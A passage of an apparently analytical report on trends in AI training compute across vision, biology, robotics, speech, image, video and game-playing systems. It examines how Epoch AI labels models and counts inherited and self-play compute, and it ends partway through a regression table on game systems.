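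The largest models now combine domains, so the vision trend depends on which models count as vision models. Epoch AI labels models by application and can give one model several labels. It counts GPT-4 and Grok 4 as both language and vision models. The labels are not always consistent. CLIP and CoCa both learned from images paired with text, but Epoch AI's comparison of language and vision puts CLIP in both domains and CoCa only in vision.

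Labeling a single model as vision can greatly change Epoch AI's vision series. The series includes LLaVA-OV-72B, which answers questions about images and video, at 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly sixteen times as much as ViT-22B. Alibaba's language model Qwen2-72B has exactly the same figure. LLaVA-OneVision, the family that includes LLaVA-OV-72B, is described on Hugging Face as a fine-tuned version of Qwen2. This explains the match, because Epoch AI counts both pretraining and fine-tuning as training compute, so the figure for a model built on another includes the earlier model's compute.

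The developers' own training compute can be estimated from their model card, lmms-lab's *llava-onevision-qwen2-72b-ov-sft*. They first trained a small connecting layer on 558,000 samples, then trained the full model on 9.9 million samples in three stages, going through each set once. At a generous 8,000 tokens per sample, the three stages used 7.9 × 10¹⁰ tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training the 73-billion-parameter model on them took 3.5 × 10²² FLOP, just over 1% of the listed total of 3.0 × 10²⁴. Adding the SigLIP encoder brings the compute used for vision to about 4 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for ViT-22B. Almost all of the listed total went into training a language model on text.

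Inherited compute affects language models too. Of Minerva's 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.5 × 10²⁴ come from PaLM. This hardly changes the language record, because PaLM is itself a language model, but it does affect the statistics. Epoch AI lists two more models based on PaLM, and three from Nvidia that, like LLaVA-OV-72B, build on Qwen2-72B. A regression or bootstrap that treats such models as independent counts the same training run several times and produces too narrow an interval. Researchers could exclude these duplicates using the database's base model field, which is filled in for 709 of 3,731 models.

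The next table shows how growth from November 2019 to September 2025 changes under different rules. Growth here is the training compute of the largest qualifying model at the end divided by that of the record model at the start, so it is as sensitive to endpoints as the earlier comparison.

| Models counted | Largest language model | Growth per year | Largest vision model | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
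| Single-domain models, without video generators | Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.4× | ViT-22B, 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.4× |
| The same, with video generators | Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.4× | Movie Gen Video, 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.0× |
| Epoch AI's separate language and vision series | Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.4× | LLaVA-OV-72B, 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.3× |
| Every model with the domain's label | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.2× | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.5× |

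Training compute for vision models has grown by 1.4 to 5.5 times a year, depending on which models count as vision models. Under the broadest rule, vision appears to have grown slightly faster than language, but only because both series end with the same model and the vision series started a little lower. The strict rule, which excludes models in the combined category, also distorts the trend for language. The record for training compute among the remaining language models has not changed since July 2024, because the developers of the largest models have added image capabilities to them.

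### Measuring vision inside a multimodal model

An alternative to labels is to divide a model's compute according to its training data. This is easiest for "native" multimodal models, which learn from text and images from the start. The training data in *More Than Seeing* (2026) consist of 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion tokens from documents with images, so visual material makes up at most 23%. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) tested a range of mixtures and found that about 70% text was best for preserving language ability. Tong and colleagues used equal amounts of text and multimodal data in some of their main experiments.

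No such breakdown is public for Grok 4. If its visual share were 1%, as in LLaVA-OV-72B, it would have used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on vision, and at 50% it would have used 2.5 × 10²⁶. Vision compute would then have grown 2.5 or about 5 times a year since Noisy Student. Even the lower estimate is 26 times ViT-22B's total, so compute used for vision could have kept growing after standalone models stalled. But the range is too wide to tell whether it grew as fast as compute for language.

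Dividing compute by data also assumes that a model learns nothing about images from text. Tong and colleagues tested this by comparing jointly trained models with others that learned only to write text or only to generate images from descriptions. At 10²¹ FLOP, the joint model followed image descriptions better than the image-only model, scoring 0.622 against 0.598, and predicted text about as well as the text-only model. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also found that language training improved visual abilities, while learning to generate images did little for other abilities. In *More Than Seeing*, visual content barely changed performance on pure text. Some of the compute used for text therefore also improves vision, so dividing by tokens would understate vision's share.

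The newest estimates, on Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard, include no separate trend for vision. The dashboard shows growth of about 10,000-fold since 2020 for the top language models. At five times a year that takes 5.7 years, so a trend starting in early 2020 would reach that total in late 2025, which suggests the estimate may contain little information about models from 2026. No known training run has used more compute than Grok 4, which may be due to missing compute figures or a change in strategy. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that the leading companies put much of their compute into experiments with more efficient training methods. Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but its list up to September 2025 contains only three.

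Large vision models are also harder to identify than large language models. In a search for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI identified 33, nearly all of them language or multimodal models. It could estimate a language model's compute from benchmark scores, and these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models with known compute. Image and video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to judge them by users' preferences and their developers' computing resources. It found no image models above the threshold and included three video generators only as speculative cases.

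## Growth in biology, robotics, speech, image and video models

The 2022 study had too few speech, robotics or image-generation models to fit a separate trend to any of them. Epoch AI has since collected enough data to fit trends for biology and for robotic manipulation, in which a robot handles objects. Image, video and speech models still have no reliable trend, partly because developers disclose little about the largest recent ones.

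### Biology before and after 2021

Biological sequence models are trained on DNA or on proteins, written as strings of amino acids. Many are Transformers trained much as language models are, to fill in or continue sequences. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated from 46 such models that their training compute grew by a factor of 8.7 to 10.4 a year from 2018 to 2023, about twice the rate for frontier models.

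The range of 8.7 to 10.4 spans three estimates, each made after removing a different share of the smallest models, and is not a confidence interval. The dataset mixed very small models with large ones, and a single line fitted it poorly, so Epoch AI removed the smallest models from each 365-day period before fitting. It had no principled way to choose a cutoff, so it reported results for removing the bottom 20%, 30% and 40%. Removing the same share from every period was sensible, because a fixed minimum would have removed mostly early models and flattened the trend. The three results are close together, so the choice between these cutoffs mattered little. But Epoch AI gave no growth rate for the unfiltered data, and the estimate describes only the larger models in the field.

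Epoch AI later analysed 361 biology models, 163 of which had compute estimates. It split these 163 into 66 protein and DNA language models and 97 specialised models, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Within each group, it kept only the models that ranked in the top four by training compute when released, which left 18 language models and 17 specialised ones. It then compared a straight trend line with one that bends once.

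The bent line fitted better in both groups. For protein language models (the analysis's name for the whole first group), the bend came in May 2021, and compute then grew by 3.7 times a year. For specialised models, the bend came a year later, and compute then grew by 2.2 times a year. Villalobos and Atanasov describe the same pattern in *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (2025) as rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021 followed by a slowdown. The next table shows how the results change with the number of top models included.

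| Models included | Protein language models: date of bend | Growth per year since | Specialised models: date of bend | Growth per year since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | May 2021 (Oct 2020–Dec 2022) | 4.0× (2.0–7.5) | Dec 2020 (Apr 2020–Oct 2022) | 2.3× (1.3–4.4) |
| Top 4 | May 2021 (Dec 2020–Oct 2022) | 3.7× (2.0–6.0) | May 2022 (Jan 2020–Nov 2022) | 2.2× (1.1–7.4) |
| Top 10 | Sept 2021 (Apr 2020–Aug 2023) | 2.7× (0.7–8.3) | Dec 2022 (Mar 2019–Oct 2023) | 4.3× (0.3–22) |

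The result for protein language models is fairly stable. For specialised models, the growth rate nearly doubles when the sample grows from the top four models to the top ten, and the interval then runs from a two-thirds decline to 22-fold growth per year. Epoch AI preferred the top four as a compromise, because using only the top one leaves just 11 models per group, while the top ten includes models far below the frontier.

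It is also uncertain whether growth slowed at all. The bent line scored better than the straight line by 2.1 points for protein language models and 6.7 for specialised models on the Bayesian information criterion, a score like the one Epoch AI applied to language models. By a common convention, a difference below 2 is negligible and one above 6 is strong. But the bootstrap intervals for both differences include values that favour the straight line. Data from before 2020 are also sparse. If the dataset lacks some large early models, it overstates both the growth before the bend and the slowdown after it. Epoch AI thinks it probably didn't miss models far above the trend, because such models attract attention.

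Judging by individual models, growth in biology training compute seems to have slowed. The largest notable biology model in 2017, DeepLoc, used 5.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. ProtBERT-BFD used 3.9 × 10²² FLOP in May 2021, which implies growth of about 18 times a year. ESM3, a protein language model from June 2024, used 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies growth of only 2.9 times a year after ProtBERT-BFD. Among specialised models, compute rose from 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP for AlphaFold 2 to 4.1 × 10²² FLOP for AlphaFold 3. That is 2.1 times a year counting from the competition AlphaFold 2 won in November 2020, or 2.5 times a year counting from its paper in July 2021.

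The training compute of the largest known models has grown even more slowly since ESM3. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs, whose larger version has 40 billion parameters. The usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the figure for ESM3. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* reports that EDEN, a 2026 model with 28 billion parameters, was trained on 9.7 trillion DNA tokens, which gives about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the same method.

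Larger models may exist, however. Epoch AI's 2026 database contains 1,196 biology models but has compute estimates for only a small subset, and it has little information about models that drug companies build for their own use. Researchers sometimes have to estimate the compute themselves, even for well-known models. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) did so for the 150-million-parameter version of Meta's protein model ESM2, getting 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP by counting parameters and tokens and 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP by scaling from a similar model with known compute.

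### Whether data limits biology models

Epoch AI's 2026 report suggests that the amount and quality of data limit progress in biology more than compute does. This is a judgement, but a rough calculation makes it plausible for proteins. The main public databases hold about 7 billion protein sequences, or 1.4 trillion tokens at an average of 200 amino acids each. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a language model designed to balance size and data, on about as many tokens, using 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

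If protein models need a similar balance, one pass through every known protein would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B reached that level in 2023, so a shortage of sequences could be slowing protein models now. But it is a poor explanation for a slowdown in 2021, when the largest model used about a fifteenth as much compute.

DNA data is more plentiful than protein data. The number of sequences in GenBank, a public DNA database, grew by 31% between 2022 and 2023, while UniProtKB, a major protein database, grew by 6.7%. Evo 2 and EDEN each trained on more than six times as many tokens as all known proteins would provide, which may be why the largest biology models are now trained on DNA.

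Many biology researchers also don't need a large training run. About one in five models in the 2026 database is a fine-tuned version of an existing model, and 58 of these build on ESM2. Universities produce most of the models, although companies are more prominent among the notable ones.

### Robotic manipulation

For robots, Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 models that researchers had tested on real manipulation tasks. It fitted a line to the 14 that were in the top five at release. The line rises from 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in January 2018 to 2.3 × 10²⁴ in August 2025, a growth rate of 4.5 times a year. Compute for frontier models elsewhere grew slightly faster, at about 4.9 times a year, and by August 2025 the leading manipulation models used about 1% as much compute as those models.

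Epoch AI does not publish an interval for the robotics slope, but it can be estimated from the 90% band around the trend line. In a linear regression, the band widens away from the middle of the data because of uncertainty in the slope. Its half-width is 1.10 OOM in January 2018 and 0.55 OOM at its narrowest, about five and a half years later. The half-width of the interval for the slope is therefore

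$$\frac{\sqrt{1.10^2 - 0.55^2}}{5.5} \approx 0.17\ \text{OOM a year}$$

The slope is 0.65 OOM a year, so growth was between roughly 3 and 7 times a year.

The 1% figure describes the trend line for the largest models, and some of the best-known robot models used much less compute. Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5 each used 6.1 × 10²² FLOP, and Figure AI's Helix used 8.8 × 10²². Each total was between 0.04% and 0.09% of the frontier trend when the model was released.

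Compute inherited from existing models explains much of the difference. PaLM-SayCan, a Google system from August 2022, used the language model PaLM unchanged to choose a robot's next steps, so its listed training compute of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is PaLM's. No later model in the robotics data exceeds it. Epoch AI separated out the robot-specific training compute for ten of the models. The largest amount was about 10²³ FLOP, for Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5, out of a total of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

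Robot-specific compute seems to have grown more slowly than total training compute for robotics models. In 2019, OpenAI used 8.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train a model from scratch, in simulation, to manipulate a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. From that model to GR00T-N1.5, robot-specific compute grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year. This estimate uses only two models, but it is half the rate for total compute. Total compute rose partly because robot developers could build on ever larger language and vision models.

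These totals also exclude compute used to generate training data. Nvidia's Cosmos video models generated some of the data for GR00T-N1, an earlier version of GR00T-N1.5. Training the largest Cosmos model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly twenty times as much as training GR00T-N1.

### Robot data and the larger models of 2026

Several developers of leading robot models, including Google and Nvidia, also train much larger models for other purposes. Epoch AI therefore argues that robotics has enough compute available but lacks the data to use it well. It bases this on conversations with experts and public commentary rather than an experiment.

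Language model developers could draw on an estimated 300 trillion tokens of good public text, but robotics has no comparable stock (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). Robot data is often produced by teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while it records its movements and camera images. Each hour of data requires a robot and an operator, and only part of the result is useful. In *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年* (Dong, 2026), an executive at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot said that robot datasets may be less than a ten-thousandth the size of those for leading language models. He thought that robots capable of everyday tasks might require 100 million hours of data. He has a commercial interest in the subject, since he runs a company that co-hosted the forum where he spoke.

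Several companies are now trying to avoid teleoperation by using video of people. Figure AI plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores, as Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore Success*. Dyna Robotics announced in August 2026 that it had trained DYNA-2 on more than a million hours of first-person video of people and saw a way to reach ten million.

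Dyna's results are the most direct evidence that more data helps. According to topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the company trained the model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million hours of video, then gave each version some robot-specific training. Their overall scores on 14 tasks were 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% respectively. On one task, turning a key in a lockbox, the version trained on a million hours succeeded 90% of the time, while the others never did. Models usually train for longer on larger datasets, so some of the improvement may come from the extra compute.

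A million hours of video is enough data to justify a larger training run. At one frame a second and 256 tokens per frame, it contains 9 × 10¹¹ tokens, three times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, although neighbouring frames repeat much of their information. In October 2026, a startup released a robot model with 50 billion parameters, according to Koetsier's *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence*. Training a model of that size on one pass through the video would take about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly three times the largest known robot-specific run of 2025.

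Academic work is still far below this scale. In *LDA-1B*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on just over 30,000 hours of data. On the same assumptions, one pass over the data takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

No public estimate exists for the training compute of GEN-1, which Generalist AI released in April 2026, and this is the most useful missing figure. The Robot Report says the company trained GEN-1 from scratch, so its training compute would be entirely robot-specific. Generalist AI says the model used more compute and more data than its predecessor, including over half a million hours of physical interaction data. The company argues in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that robot models improve predictably with more data and compute, as language models do.

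### Image, video and speech

Epoch AI's list of notable models includes 19 dedicated image generators with compute estimates, 14 of them from 2021 and 2022. Compute rose quickly in those two years, from 4.7 × 10²² FLOP for OpenAI's DALL-E to 5.1 × 10²³ for Google's Parti. No later image generator in the list used more compute than Parti, and Stable Diffusion 3 used a tenth as much in 2024. But developers have not disclosed the compute of many newer image generators, and some multimodal models also produce images. The list has too few models from before 2021 and after 2022 to show a meaningful trend.

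There is even less data on video models. Meta's Movie Gen Video used 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in October 2024. The only earlier dedicated video model in the list, VideoMAE V2, used 9.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, but it recognises what happens in videos rather than generating them. Epoch AI lists three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, as speculative cases above 10²⁵ FLOP, but neither company has disclosed their training compute.

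Epoch AI's comparison of these generators with Movie Gen puts Movie Gen's compute at slightly under 10²⁵, six times the figure in Epoch AI's list. If the lower figure is right, Sora could have used several times as much compute as Movie Gen and still have stayed below 10²⁵.

Speech models have better compute estimates, but their training compute has not grown steadily either. It stopped rising after the jump in January 2020. The four later speech models in the list all used less than the January 2020 model, between 3.9 × 10²¹ and 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The newest, OpenAI's Whisper from 2022, used about half as much as the January 2020 model. Since then, speech has become one of several abilities of large multimodal models such as GPT-4o.

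A straight line fitted to all nine speech models still gives growth of 3.6 times a year, close to the 2022 study's estimate of 4.0 for vision. Nearly all of this growth comes from the single jump, so two domains can have similar fitted growth rates even if their compute grew in very different ways.

### Growth rates across domains

The next table compares the available estimates. The language figures come from Epoch AI's current summary, and the vision growth rate comes from the 2022 study. The biology samples include models from before the bend in the growth trend, so the recent growth rates for biology are based on fewer models than the table lists.

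| Domain | Period | Growth per year | Interval | Models | Largest known model, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, frontier models | Since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× | Not stated | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4, multimodal, 2025) |
| Vision | 2009–2022 | 4.0× | 3.1–5.1× | 25 | 1.9 × 10²³ (ViT-22B, 2023) |
| Biological sequences, larger models | 2018–2023 | 8.7–10.4× | None given | 46 before filtering | 6.2 × 10²³ (xTrimoPGLM-100B, 2023) |
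| Protein and DNA language models, top 4 | After May 2021 | 3.7× | 2.0–6.0× | 18 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ (Evo 2, 2025) |
| Specialised protein models, top 4 | After May 2022 | 2.2× | 1.1–7.4× | 17 | 4.1 × 10²² (AlphaFold 3, 2024) |
| Robotic manipulation, top 5 | 2018–2025 | 4.5× | About 3–7× | 14 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ (PaLM-SayCan, 2022) |
| Image generation | 2014–2024 | No reliable fit | – | 19 | 5.1 × 10²³ (Parti, 2022) |
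| Video | 2023–2025 | No reliable fit | – | 3 | 3 × 10²⁴ (Cosmos, 2025) |
| Speech | 2012–2022 | No reliable fit | – | 9 | 8.2 × 10²¹ (ContextNet, 2020) |

These domains do not seem to share a stable growth rate. A rate of 4.5 times a year falls within every interval in the table, but this is weak evidence for a common rate because the intervals are wide and the periods differ. The interval for specialised protein models, for example, includes both near-stagnation and growth faster than in language. Training compute in biology grew 8.7 to 10.4 times a year from 2018 to 2023, but probably at less than half that rate after 2021. The records for training compute in speech and image generation have not risen for years.

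It is more common for training compute to grow quickly from a low start and then slow down. Language, biology and speech fit this pattern, and image generation may too, although missing data could make its growth appear to slow when it hasn't. Robotics is less clear because Epoch AI fitted only a straight line to the data. Weather forecasting also fits the pattern. The compute used by its largest model rose from 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in March 2020 to 4.0 × 10²² in July 2023, or about 13 times a year, but no notable weather model up to September 2025 has used more.

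Any domain that grows faster than the frontier has to slow once it catches up. At 18 times a year from May 2021, biology models would have caught up by the end of 2022. How close each domain came to the frontier before it slowed is therefore more informative than the slowdown itself. Language models slowed after they had reached the frontier, as the catch-up explanation predicts. The largest speech model of January 2020 was at about a quarter of the frontier trend's compute, and the largest biology model of May 2021 was at about a seventh. The largest weather model of 2023 was at about a two-hundredth.

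Biology then fell further behind, and in early 2025 Evo 2 used about a fiftieth of the compute that the frontier trend would predict. Catching up with the frontier cannot explain why growth slowed in domains that were still well below it. Developers in those domains could have used more compute without building larger clusters than already existed, so something else must have limited them, such as a lack of data, money or expected benefit.

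## What the record of game-playing systems shows

Games are the only group for which Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend. The training compute of game-playing systems varies enormously, and for some of the best-known systems the estimate depends on whether researchers count the compute used for practice games.

### Estimates for individual systems

Researchers have trained programs to play games since the 1950s. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.3 × 10⁸ FLOP for Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program and 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP for TD-Gammon, IBM's 1992 backgammon program, so compute doubled about every two years. DQN, which DeepMind trained to play Atari video games in 2013, used only 156 times as much compute as TD-Gammon. Two years later, a version of AlphaGo used 680,000 times as much as DQN.

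The table gives every system with a games label in Epoch AI's list of notable models.

| Date | System | Game | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2013 | DQN | Atari | DeepMind | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Jul 2014 | SmooCT | Poker | University College London | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Oct 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | Go | DeepMind | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Jan 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | Go | DeepMind | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
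| Jan 2017 | DeepStack | Poker | University of Alberta and partners | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Aug 2017 | TI7 Dota 1v1 | Dota 2, one against one | OpenAI | 6.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Aug 2017 | Libratus | Poker, two players | Carnegie Mellon University | 5.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Oct 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Go | DeepMind | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Oct 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Go | DeepMind | 3.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Dec 2017 | AlphaZero | Go, chess, shogi | DeepMind | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
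| Feb 2018 | IMPALA | Atari and 3D tasks | DeepMind | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Jul 2018 | FTW | Capture the flag | DeepMind | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Feb 2019 | Hanabi 4 player | Hanabi | DeepMind and partners | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Feb 2019 | KataGo | Go | Jane Street | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Jul 2019 | Pluribus | Poker, six players | Facebook | 6.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Oct 2019 | AlphaStar | StarCraft II | DeepMind | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Nov 2019 | MuZero | Go, chess, shogi, Atari | DeepMind | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ |
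| Dec 2019 | OpenAI Five | Dota 2, teams of five | OpenAI | 6.7 × 10²² |
| Dec 2019 | OpenAI Five Rerun | Dota 2, teams of five | OpenAI | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Jul 2021 | GOAT | Many generated 3D games | DeepMind | 2.4 × 10²² |
| Dec 2021 | Student of Games | Chess, Go, poker, Scotland Yard | DeepMind | 3.7 × 10²² |
| May 2022 | Gato | Atari, plus text and robotics | DeepMind | 4.0 × 10²¹ |
| Oct 2022 | AlphaTensor | Matrix multiplication, set up as a game | DeepMind | 7.1 × 10²⁰ |
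| Jan 2023 | DreamerV3 | Atari, Minecraft and others | DeepMind and University of Toronto | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |

Later systems for the same game often used less training compute. On these figures, compared with AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Zero used a third as much, AlphaZero a seventeenth and KataGo about an eightieth. Libratus and Pluribus both beat professional poker players, but Pluribus used 8,300 times less compute. Across games, the estimates for systems published within four months of each other in 2019 differ by a factor of 1.7 million.

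Better training methods explain part of the fall in training compute for Go. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that KataGo reached the level of a strong professional, or perhaps slightly above, after a week on several dozen graphics chips. Wu estimates that KataGo used about a fifth as much compute for practice games as Leela Zero, an open-source project based on AlphaZero, to reach the same strength. The saving was 30- to 100-fold at amateur level. The robotics researcher Eric Jang, in *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), puts KataGo's overall reduction in compute at 40-fold.

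When DeepMind published AlphaStar in 2019, it was the largest training run of any kind in the list, with more than three times the compute of T5-11B. But no later game system used more compute, and by the end of 2021 Student of Games used about a fiftieth as much as the largest language model in the list.

Epoch AI's list also lacks compute estimates for several influential Atari systems, including Double DQN, A3C and the 2015 version of DQN. Small research models rarely qualify as notable. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* gives *Scaling scaling laws with board games* as an example of a paper that Epoch AI leaves out, partly because the paper's models used little compute.

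### Counting compute in self-play

AlphaZero learned by self-play, which means that it generated its own training data by playing against itself. Silver and colleagues (2017), who developed it, describe a cycle of playing and learning. AlphaZero chooses the moves for both sides by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses a neural network to evaluate the positions it reaches. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move, **p**, and a predicted result, *v*. The search produces better move probabilities, **π**, and the finished game supplies the actual result, *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to minimise

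$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term of AlphaZero's loss function penalises wrong predictions of the game's result, the second moves the network's choices towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. AlphaZero then plays new games with the improved network.

Playing takes far more compute than learning. An update costs about three forward passes for each position, whereas choosing one move takes 800 search steps, each with roughly one forward pass. DeepMind updated AlphaZero's Go network 700,000 times on batches of 4,096 positions, which is equivalent to

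$$700{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \times 3 \approx 8.6 \times 10^{9}\ \text{forward passes}$$

The number of practice games is less certain. As Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, noticed, the first version of the AlphaZero paper reported 21 million games of Go in 34 hours, and the second reported 140 million in 13 days. The number of updates was the same in both. At about 200 moves a game, the larger figure gives

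$$(1.4 \times 10^{8}) \times 200 \times 800 \approx 2.2 \times 10^{13}\ \text{forward passes}$$

Generating games therefore took about 2,600 times as much compute as updating the network, or about 390 times as much using the smaller number of games. Both ratios are slightly too high because some search steps need no new evaluation, but it still accounted for well over 99% of the operations.

In DQN, by contrast, playing added only about 1% to the compute used for training. The system chose each action with a single forward pass, then updated its network on 32 stored examples, which took about as much compute as 96 forward passes. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which reported 300,000-fold growth since AlexNet, leaves playing out of its DQN estimate. It multiplies 2.5 million multiply-and-add steps per forward pass by 5 million updates of 32 examples each. At two operations per step and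 the equivalent of three forward passes per example, this comes to about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The same omission would lower AlphaGo Zero's total by a factor of hundreds.

The treatment of practice games probably explains why the estimates for AlphaGo Zero differ so much. OpenAI's figure was about 1,800 petaflop/s-days, according to iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law*, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepMind updated the final AlphaGo Zero network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, and a forward pass through its 79 convolutional layers takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The updates alone therefore took

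$$3 \times (3.3 \times 10^{10}) \times (3.1 \times 10^{6}) \times 2{,}048 \approx 6.3 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is almost exactly Epoch AI's figure of 6.5 × 10²⁰. The 29 million practice games, at 200 moves each and 1,600 search steps per move, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is within a factor of two of OpenAI's figure.

Epoch AI's AlphaZero entry also seems to leave out self-play. It lists 5,064 chips, about 5,000 of which generated games. If its figure of 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP covered all of them for 34 hours, each chip would have run at less than an eighth of the peak speed of the graphics chips that trained AlexNet in 2012.

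The lower figures are fairly recent. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counted two models from 2017 above 10²³ FLOP and noted that the first models of that size played games. The current list has none from 2017. Epoch AI's documentation lets researchers calculate training compute from chip time or from "backpropagation gradient updates", and the second method would exclude the compute used for self-play. A switch to that method might explain the lower figures, but this is an inference, because Epoch AI's *Changelog* does not mention a change in how it counts self-play.

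If Epoch AI counted only updates for some systems, its list mixes those estimates with ones based on chip time, which cover everything the chips did and can include choosing moves in practice games. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, used chip time to estimate AlphaStar's training compute at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, based on 12 agents training for 44 days with 32 processors each. A commenter pointed out that Lyzhov had used the speed of a whole processor board for each chip, and corrected the figure to 6 × 10²². An earlier estimate was higher, at 2.4 × 10²⁴, because it assumed that 600 agents each trained for the full 14 days of an earlier experiment. Lyzhov argued that most of those agents were older versions, kept as opponents and no longer learning.

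Epoch AI's figure for AlphaStar, 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, falls between the two chip-time results. AlphaGo Zero used slightly more training compute than AlphaStar when self-play is included, so the compute used by the largest game systems did not grow between 2017 and 2019. If self-play is left out, Epoch AI's figure makes it look as if AlphaStar used 170 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

Games are also hard to compare with language. Developers of language models train mostly on text that people have already written, so they use no compute to produce it, whereas AlphaZero generates its data by playing against itself. Counting only updates measures the compute used to learn from the data, and adding self-play gives the total the developer had to run. The choice can reverse a ranking, as it does for AlphaGo Zero and GNMT, Google's 2016 translation model. AlphaGo Zero used a tenth as much compute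 as GNMT if only updates count, but 24 times as much if self-play is included.

A similar problem now affects language models, because developers also train them with reinforcement learning on answers the models generate themselves. When Epoch AI converts compute into cost, it assumes chips run at 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pretraining, because generating answers uses chips less efficiently.

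### The 2022 fit and its negative doubling time

Sevilla and colleagues analyzed 13 game-playing systems from 2009 to 2022. In their trend line, training compute grows by 0.8 orders of magnitude a year (95% interval 0.0 to 1.1). The doubling time is 4.5 months (interval −4.1 to 35.5 months).

A negative doubling time means that compute is shrinking, so a value of −4.1 months means that it halves every 4.1 months. The interval includes this value because the doubling time in months is 3.61 divided by the slope in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, which makes it negative when the slope is negative. As a positive slope falls towards zero, the doubling time grows without limit, from 36 months at 0.1 OOM a year to 30 years at 0.01. At −0.01 OOM a year it is −30 years, and it moves towards zero as the decline steepens.

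The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the bootstrapped doubling times. Resamples in which compute shrank have negative doubling times, so they come first in numerical order, followed by those in which it grew fastest. Since the 2.5th percentile is negative, at least one resample in forty showed shrinking compute. The share cannot have been much larger, because the 2.5th percentile of the slope rounds to 0.0.

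The printed interval for doubling time is therefore misleading. It includes zero months, which would mean infinitely fast growth, and excludes ten years, which is consistent with the data. The interval for the slope is easier to interpret. It implies that compute for games may have doubled as often as every 3.3 months or may not have grown at all.

The central estimate for games is close to the one for language, which had a doubling time of 4.8 months, so these data do not show slower growth in games. They are too scattered to establish a rate. The standard error for games, calculated by the method used earlier for vision and language, is about 0.28 OOM a year, more than three times the one for language. Training compute for games could have grown roughly 0.5 OOM a year more slowly than for language, or 0.6 faster. The range is rough because the interval for games is lopsided.

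Sevilla and colleagues mention three possible reasons for the lack of a trend: sparse data, different scaling laws in different games, and a less systematic push by the field. They also excluded models whose compute was more than two standard deviations below the average for their time, which removed some of the scatter. The excluded models often played games new to the field, such as poker, Hanabi and hide-and-seek.

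The next table shows ordinary regressions on Epoch AI's current estimates. The intervals reflect only the scatter around each fitted line.

| Systems included | Number | Slope in OOM a year (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled only as games, 2013–2021 | 21 | 0.60 (0.22 to 0.97) | 3.9× |
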